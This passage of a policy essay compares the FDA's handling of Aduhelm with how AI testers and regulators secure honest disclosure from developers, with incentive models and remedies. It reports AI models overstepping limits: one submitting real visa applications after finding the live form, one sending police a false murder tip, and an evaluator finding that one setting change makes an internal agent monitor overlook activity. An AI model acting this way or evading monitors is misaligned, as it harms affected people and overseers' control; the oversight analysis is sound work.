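The FDA then prepared for a meeting of its outside advisers in November 2020. The agency and the company normally write separate briefing papers so the advisers can compare them. This time they wrote one together, which the FDA had done only nine times before, always for cancer drugs. Biogen saw drafts of the FDA's replies to Biogen's arguments. FDA staff once asked Biogen to take a paragraph the agency had written and move it into the company's section. The statisticians received the draft two or three days before their comments were due, at least a month after their colleagues had started writing.

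None of the 11 advisers recommended approval. In April 2021 a council of senior FDA experts also responded unfavourably to ordinary approval. Three weeks later the FDA told Biogen that it would consider accelerated approval, which lets a company rely on an indirect sign of benefit, in this case the reduction in plaque. The FDA had never asked the outside advisers about this option. On 7 June it approved Aduhelm for everyone with Alzheimer's disease, although the trials had covered only the early stages. Three of the advisers resigned, and in July the FDA narrowed the label. In 2022 Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, restricted coverage to patients in approved studies.

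### How the FDA defended its role

An internal FDA review, finished a week before the approval, found the collaboration appropriate but conceded that it "exceeded the norm in some respects". The reviewers pointed out that Alzheimer's patients badly needed a treatment and that agency policy allowed extra help in such cases. Dunn had also thought that one of the two trials might be "a home run". But the reviewers criticised the joint briefing paper because the FDA's own experts had not agreed on what the data meant.

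The congressional staff replied that the FDA had agreed to work with Biogen before doing the analysis that might have justified such optimism. This answers the point about the trial well, but it doesn't answer the point about patients' needs. After the report appeared, the FDA said it frequently interacts with companies during approvals, and Biogen said it stood by the integrity of its actions, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Federal investigation blames FDA, Biogen for Aduhelm scandal*.

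An internal Biogen document called for a "high-touch engagement strategy with regulators", so the company certainly meant to influence the FDA. But the FDA was enthusiastic too. Dunn proposed the first formal meeting, and the agency recommended a label so broad that some Biogen managers feared for the company's credibility. Kwak's idea of cultural capture fits these facts better than a trade of favours, but so does ordinary hope for a treatment, which would have affected officials even if they had never met anyone from Biogen. Carpenter and Moss also require a repeated pattern before they call an agency captured, and this was a single approval.

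The officials had little to fear from Biogen, which couldn't sell the drug in the United States without their approval. As in banking, they deferred to the company even though their access was guaranteed.

### Why early advice is still worth having

Despite the Aduhelm case, regulators have reason to stay in close contact with companies. More than half of the refusal letters that Lurie and colleagues studied called for a new clinical trial. If a company learns at the planning stage what evidence the FDA will accept, it may avoid spending years on a trial that can't answer the question, and patients may avoid taking part in one. Advice can't make an ineffective drug work, however, and none of these studies measured how many wasted trials it prevents.

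The FDA also had reason to be interested in drugs like Aduhelm. In September 2022 Biogen and its partner Eisai announced that a similar antibody, lecanemab, had slowed patients' decline in a trial of 1,795 people. The result supports Dunn's hope that such drugs could help. It also shows that a company could run a conclusive trial, which weakens the case for approving Aduhelm without one.

An official who advises a company before a trial on what to measure can still accept a bad result. Joint work on the results is riskier, because an official who has spent a year looking for a favourable reading of the data has a personal stake in it. UK AISI's testers face a milder version of this problem when they suggest a repair to a model's safeguards and then test it. They may want the repair to work, but they can't easily convince themselves that it did if the model still explains how to make a weapon.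 Wishful thinking is easier when they judge why a model behaved well, as in the dispute over Anthropic's newer models.

UK AISI reported results under developers' names before the FDA released its first letters on pending drugs. But the FDA has now promised to publish every new refusal letter, whereas UK AISI still chooses which results to publish. If the FDA keeps its promise, outsiders who see no letter will know that it has not refused a drug, but they can infer very little about a model from the lack of a UK AISI report.

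## Which rules could keep disclosure reliable?

A remedy for unreliable disclosure has to change the incentives of both the developer and the tester. The developer discloses an adverse finding when its gain from hiding it, g, is at most pδv/(1−δ), where p is the chance of discovery, v the value of a round of good relations and δ the discount factor. The tester publishes an adverse finding when its gain from publishing, b, is at least δ(qa+rc)/(1−δ), where q is the risk of losing access and r the risk of political punishment. Most proposals improve one or two of these quantities, and some worsen another.

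### A legal right to test

A law that guarantees access reduces q to zero. The European Commission, which enforces the EU's AI Act, has had a right of access since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict access to them and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The Commission's AI Office can also demand documents and order a company to correct problems, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

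The office started by sending its first formal written requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for the makers of the riskiest models. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such companies, recalls in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office had been "very cooperative" until then. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews story, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic received requests about the summer's break-ins at outside organisations after officials judged the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission's spokesman had warned on 11 September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models. No compulsory model test or fine seems to have become public by early December.

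A right of access on its own can weaken the developer's reason to be honest. Testers who must examine every model can't threaten to end the relationship, as testers in a voluntary scheme can. A developer caught hiding something would still get free expert testing and would lose only goodwill. With δ = 0.9 and p = 0.5, honesty is the developer's better choice as long as g is at most 4.5. If goodwill makes up half of v, that limit falls to 2.25. A right to internal documents that raised p to 0.8 would lift the limit to 3.6, and adding a fine of 2 for concealment would lift it to 5.2. The EU's law provides for both access to documents and fines. A statute also raises δ, since ministers can't easily close an office that the law requires.

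The Commission may have too few staff to use its powers. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when those powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Legal experts also disagree about whether the Act covers the summer's incidents. And a company can keep a model out of Europe, much as Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 from every foreign organisation.

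Britain has not decided whether to follow. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament on 8 July that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach, according to eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). He also pointed out that UK AISI already received recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. Less than two months later, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without British testing. A British statute might have let ministers fine Anthropic, but it would not have changed what the White House wanted. Drafters would also have to decide whether the duty covered only the model or also the agent that a company builds from it by adding tools, passwords and internet access.

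### Duties to report

A duty to report penalizes a developer if officials learn that it failed to disclose. American states have led in adopting such duties. The table lists their main rules alongside the European ones and a White House statement of October 2026.

| Source of the duty | What the developer must do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents; send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months | In force since January 2026 |
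| New York, RAISE Act | Publish its safety plans; report safety incidents within 72 hours | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Publish a safety framework; hire an independent auditor every year | Audits start in 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Report serious incidents; answer the AI Office's questions | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| White House statement | Disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm | No stated penalty |

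California's rule on internal use comes closest to requiring a company to disclose what its own staff have found. It covers "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from such use (quoted in Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*), but it requires only a summary, which the company writes.

A fine for concealment, like a forfeited bond, deters only in proportion to the chance of discovery. A company that sees a one-in-ten chance of discovery will treat the EU's maximum fine of 3% of yearly turnover as 0.3%, or about one day's sales. A month's delay to an important model could easily cost more. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which a large developer would hardly notice.

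Protecting employees who speak up may do more to keep disclosure reliable than raising the fine. The AI Office has opened a confidential channel for them. Suppose testers would discover a hidden finding 10% of the time, and five employees know about it, each with a 10% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance of detection, p, rises from 0.1 to 0.47, and the largest g at which honesty is the better choice rises from 0.9 to 4.2. Colleagues who face the same pressures probably don't decide independently, so the true increases would be smaller.

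The weakest part of these laws is the definition of a reportable event. Californian officials said that the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the state's threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* by GovAI, a think tank. OpenAI did notify the EU, though Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. GovAI wants the duty to cover near misses and incidents during training and internal use, with independent investigations of the serious ones. More reports would help officials notice patterns but could overwhelm small offices.

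### A threat in October, an offer in November

The White House announced its reporting duty without waiting for a law. On 8 October Anthropic told the State Department that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's website. The model was supposed to complete a practice form, but it found the real one when the practice form failed to load (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). In response, the president's AI task force publicly called the activity "fraudulent" and said that reporting was "not optional" for any AI company, but did not say how it would punish companies that stayed silent (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*).

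Anthropic reported itself and received a public rebuke in response, which raises g for the next company with something to disclose. But Anthropic had known about the incidents since late September, and officials could reasonably object to the delay.

A duty to report doesn't help when a developer is unaware of an incident, either. In July, another Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. The company noticed in late September and told the police in early October. Most of the delay came before anyone at Anthropic knew, so better logs would have helped more than a stricter deadline. Three federal agencies asked for such logs in voluntary guidance in mid-October. The guidance covers near misses and incidents in which a model significantly oversteps its operator's controls, even if nobody outside the company is affected.

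On 12 November the task force changed its approach and advised agencies to limit regulatory liability for at least 12 months, because the old standards for taking action might discourage companies from sharing information. The Chinese financial site JRJ carried this account, which relies on an anonymous official. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* describes the relief as a reward for companies that report voluntarily.

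Leniency lowers g, as Kaplow and Shavell's theory recommends, but a temporary promise risks the ratchet effect. A company that reports in the eleventh month has to guess how officials will use the information in the thirteenth, after the promise has expired. Federal agencies also can't waive the claims of private plaintiffs, and Hoefer points out that a candid report is the evidence a plaintiff needs to show what a company knew and when. It is too early to tell whether reports have increased.

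### Publishing by rule

A tester that decides case by case whether to publish is open to pressure over each decision. If UK AISI had to publish a result for every model 60 days after release, a developer would have less reason to treat a blunt report as a hostile act, so q should fall. The tester would also be embarrassed if it broke the rule by staying silent. Suppose that embarrassment counts as a loss of 2. A tester that gains only 1 from publishing would then act as if it gained 3, so it would publish even when the threshold is 2.7.

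*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) suggests publishing in tiers. The company and an oversight body would receive the full report, including trade secrets. For every evaluation, the public would receive a statement of its scope, result and limits. If the company withheld material that the evaluator needed, the evaluator could report that the evidence was insufficient. This last rule is valuable because, at present, a developer that restricts access may get a more favorable report.

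A publication rule could drive developers out of a voluntary scheme, whereas drug companies can't avoid the FDA. An office can also drop its own publication policy under political orders, as the US centre's halt in June showed, so only a statute would lower r.

### Rotation and limits on later jobs

In the basic model, patience makes the developer honest but also makes the tester reluctant to publish. Rotating testers among companies can reduce that reluctance while keeping the developer honest. If a tester has an even chance of moving to another company's models after each round, that tester's δ for this developer falls from 0.9 to 0.45. With q = 0.3, the threshold for publishing falls from 2.7 to about 0.25. The developer's δ stays at 0.9 because it still expects to deal with the same office.

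Rotating staff works only if the person who rotates decides what to publish. The head of the institute usually makes the final decision, does not rotate, and would have to deal with the loss of access. The evidence from other fields is also mixed. Factory inspections became less informative when the same FDA investigator returned, but the bank studies did not isolate the effect of familiarity.

Limits on later employment reduce the reward for silence, which the tester's condition leaves out. American law already makes some senior bank examiners wait one year after leaving their job before doing paid work for a bank they supervised. Charnock and colleagues recommend similar cooling-off periods for AI evaluators, mainly to keep trade secrets from competitors. They note that evaluators bound by these periods might be less of a risk than a developer's own employees, who can often join a rival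 directly. Kalkar and colleagues would also exclude evaluators who own shares in the company they evaluate, and stop evaluators from selling it advice.

Recruitment is the main difficulty. A year away from the industry sets back an AI specialist more than it does a bank examiner, because knowledge of the models goes out of date within months. Governments could pay people during that year, though the US centre's budget would cover only a few of them.

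### The Gujarat experiment

Economists have tested several rules of this kind together, on auditors of factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required heavily polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high pollution risked losing a client. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator for two years. They put 233 of 473 factories, chosen at random, under new rules and left the rest under the old ones. Under the new rules:

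- the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random
- auditors received a fixed fee from a common pool instead of payment from the factory
- technical staff returned to a random sample of factories and repeated the measurements
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their figures matched the repeat measurements

Under the old system, auditors reported suspiciously many readings just below the legal limit. For particulates, a form of air pollution, they reported that 7% of factories broke the limit, when 59% did. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report an illegal reading as legal. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules and were more truthful under the new ones, so the incentives seem to have mattered more than the auditors' character.

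Factories under the new rules also cut their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The worst polluters made most of the cuts, probably because they faced the heaviest penalties if the regulator learned the truth. Honest reporting raised p, the chance of discovery, so the regulator could deter pollution with the powers it already had.

This is the strongest evidence for any remedy, because the researchers chose the factories at random and checked the auditors' figures against independent measurements. It can't show which rule had the largest effect, because the auditors faced them all at once. Random assignment and the common pool removed the auditors' fear of losing a client, which is like setting q to zero. The repeat checks and the bonus raised b, the gain from telling the truth.

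The state already pays government AI testers. They might fear losing access rather than income, so a common payment pool would not help them, but repeat checks would. If the American testers repeated a random fifth of UK AISI's tests, and the British did the same for them, a tester that suppressed one finding would have a 20% chance of being exposed, and one that suppressed five would have a 67% chance. Both would need the same version of the model and the freedom to contradict each other in public. In Gujarat, the factories also could not turn away an auditor they disliked, and the law set a numerical limit for each pollutant.

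### Private verifiers

The Gujarat rules apply more directly to independent verification organisations, which would be licensed private bodies that check AI systems against set criteria. Kalkar and colleagues propose a similar design, in which companies would pay compulsory fees into a fund and an administrator would choose and pay the verifier. They cite the credit-rating agencies of the 2000s as a warning. Banks paid the agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that failed to get a top rating from one agency could go to another.

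Legislators are mostly building the market without this protection. California passed a law in September 2026 that licenses verifiers but doesn't oblige any developer to use one. Illinois does require audits, but under its law developers "annually retain a third party", so each company picks its own auditor. The auditor has to be financially independent of the company, though it will presumably still want to be hired again. The accord that six companies signed at the White House in September also endorsed audits (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), and there too the companies hire the auditors. Officials might also let industry leaders set up their own body for safety standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026).

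Connecticut's pilot scheme instead rewards companies that pass verification by letting them use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. The reward raises v, the value of staying on good terms, but it also makes a lenient verifier more attractive to companies.

Even a well-designed fund would have to draw on a small pool of qualified evaluators, many of whom share a social circle and a way of thinking with the developers' staff. Choosing among them at random would therefore do little to prevent cultural capture. A federal bill introduced in July 2026 would have the Commerce Department license the verifiers. That would put them under the same department as the US centre and leave them equally exposed to political orders.

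### Evaluators inside the companies

An evaluator who works in a company's offices could learn what its staff know about a danger and when they found out. METR tried this at Anthropic in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. The evaluator found that changing a single setting could make the system misclassify an agent's activity and probably overlook it. METR thought an outsider would have been very unlikely to find this flaw.

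A second trial showed how much depends on the terms. METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They could not question the model involved or look directly at data from the company's infrastructure, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

In September the chief executives of both companies promised to go further. Dario Amodei said that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to host evaluators on a continuing basis, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised access like an employee's. If they keep these promises, p could rise more than under any other voluntary remedy. Raising p from 0.1 to 0.4 would increase the largest g at which a developer does better by being honest from 0.9 to 3.6.

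Soon after the commitments, tensions over publishing findings were already threatening the evaluators' independence, according to Kalkar and colleagues. Charnock and colleagues want detailed public reports at least every three months. Under their proposal, the developer could remove sensitive details but not unflattering ones, and the evaluators would tell readers if the cuts affected the conclusions. But Charnock and colleagues also mention that a contract could let the developer withdraw before publication. Such a clause would undo much of the benefit, because a company could leave whenever the findings were bad. If companies had to announce every assessment when it began, outsiders would at least notice when one ended without a report.

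Access also doesn't make an evaluator independent. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) studied 12 African evaluation projects and three international joint tests. Evaluators who designed their own tests but relied on others for computers, funding or models never achieved more than partial independence. Evaluators inside a company would depend on it for nearly everything and would work alongside the people they were assessing. Their findings might not reach governments quickly either, since Charnock and colleagues would have them report a concern to a public body only if it was serious and the company had failed to resolve it. Charnock and colleagues also warn that evaluators might have to move staff away from pre-release testing.

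### Supervision on the banking model

Supervision would give officials, rather than private evaluators, inside access to developers, backed by legal powers. Wills's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* proposes a law that would forbid activities such as training very large models unless the developer accepted supervision. Officials could read internal documents, sit in on meetings and interview employees at every level. If they found a problem, they could give informal advice, require changes, delay a release or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

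This would raise p and give American officials the moderate penalties they now lack. It would also be affordable, because so few companies build the most advanced models that each could have a permanent team.

Wills concedes that supervisors can become too deferential to an industry that pays much better, and can use their discretion arbitrarily. The record of Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors suggests that even experienced staff with strong powers can become too deferential. Wills's longer paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, therefore reserves supervision for cases where no other approach can work, the goal outweighs the risks of official discretion, and supervision could achieve that goal. Wills thinks frontier AI meets these conditions. That is harder to accept for the United States at present, because supervision would give wide discretion to officials whom the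 White House has been drawing closer, as PBS News reported in November.

### Federal research centres as assessors

Executive Order 14409 has the NSA both set the secret threshold for a covered model and decide which models meet it. A more modest American proposal, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), would split up this work by bringing in federally funded research centres as outside assessors, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and a centre run by the non-profit MITRE. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

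These centres have secure buildings and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't need developers' money. A second set of experts would also make it harder for one office to suppress a finding. But the proposal leaves access voluntary, so q doesn't change, and the centres depend on the Defense Department, so r may not fall much. Adding an assessor also takes time, and the whole review has to fit into 30 days.

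### The case for staying voluntary

Supporters of the present system can point out that UK AISI, which has no power to compel anyone, has published findings that embarrassed the companies it relies on. The European Commission has far stronger powers but has so far used them mainly to ask questions. The comparison is a little unfair because the EU's powers are only four months old, but laws take years to write and can be out of date by the time they take effect.

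Voluntary testers can also change their methods quickly. UK AISI redesigned its cyber tests within about two months of the summer's incident. If a statute had prescribed the tests, the institute might have needed new rules before changing them.

The more important argument against a legal duty to disclose is that it could make developers less candid. This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Developers have given testers models with their safeguards removed and the full text of the models' reasoning. A cautious lawyer might refuse to hand these over under a law that didn't clearly require it, and a company under a legal duty may answer only the exact question asked. But banks reported more of their bad loans under the tougher examiners, who were legally entitled to the files.

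A voluntary system also puts the burden on the wrong companies. Charnock and colleagues observe that developers who let evaluators in take on legal and reputational risks that those who refuse avoid. Voluntary participation also limits the other remedies, because strict publication rules, repeat checks and access to internal documents would all make testing less comfortable for developers, who can leave if it becomes too uncomfortable.

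A narrow law could avoid some of this conflict. It could require developers to provide each major model in time for testing and to list the dangerous-capability tests their own staff had run. Testers would have to publish a list of completed evaluations. Everything else, including early warnings and half-finished results, could stay voluntary and confidential. Dye's theory suggests that the developer's list would make its silence about results more informative. The law could also require a minimum set of tests, so that companies could not skip a test whose result they would rather not know.
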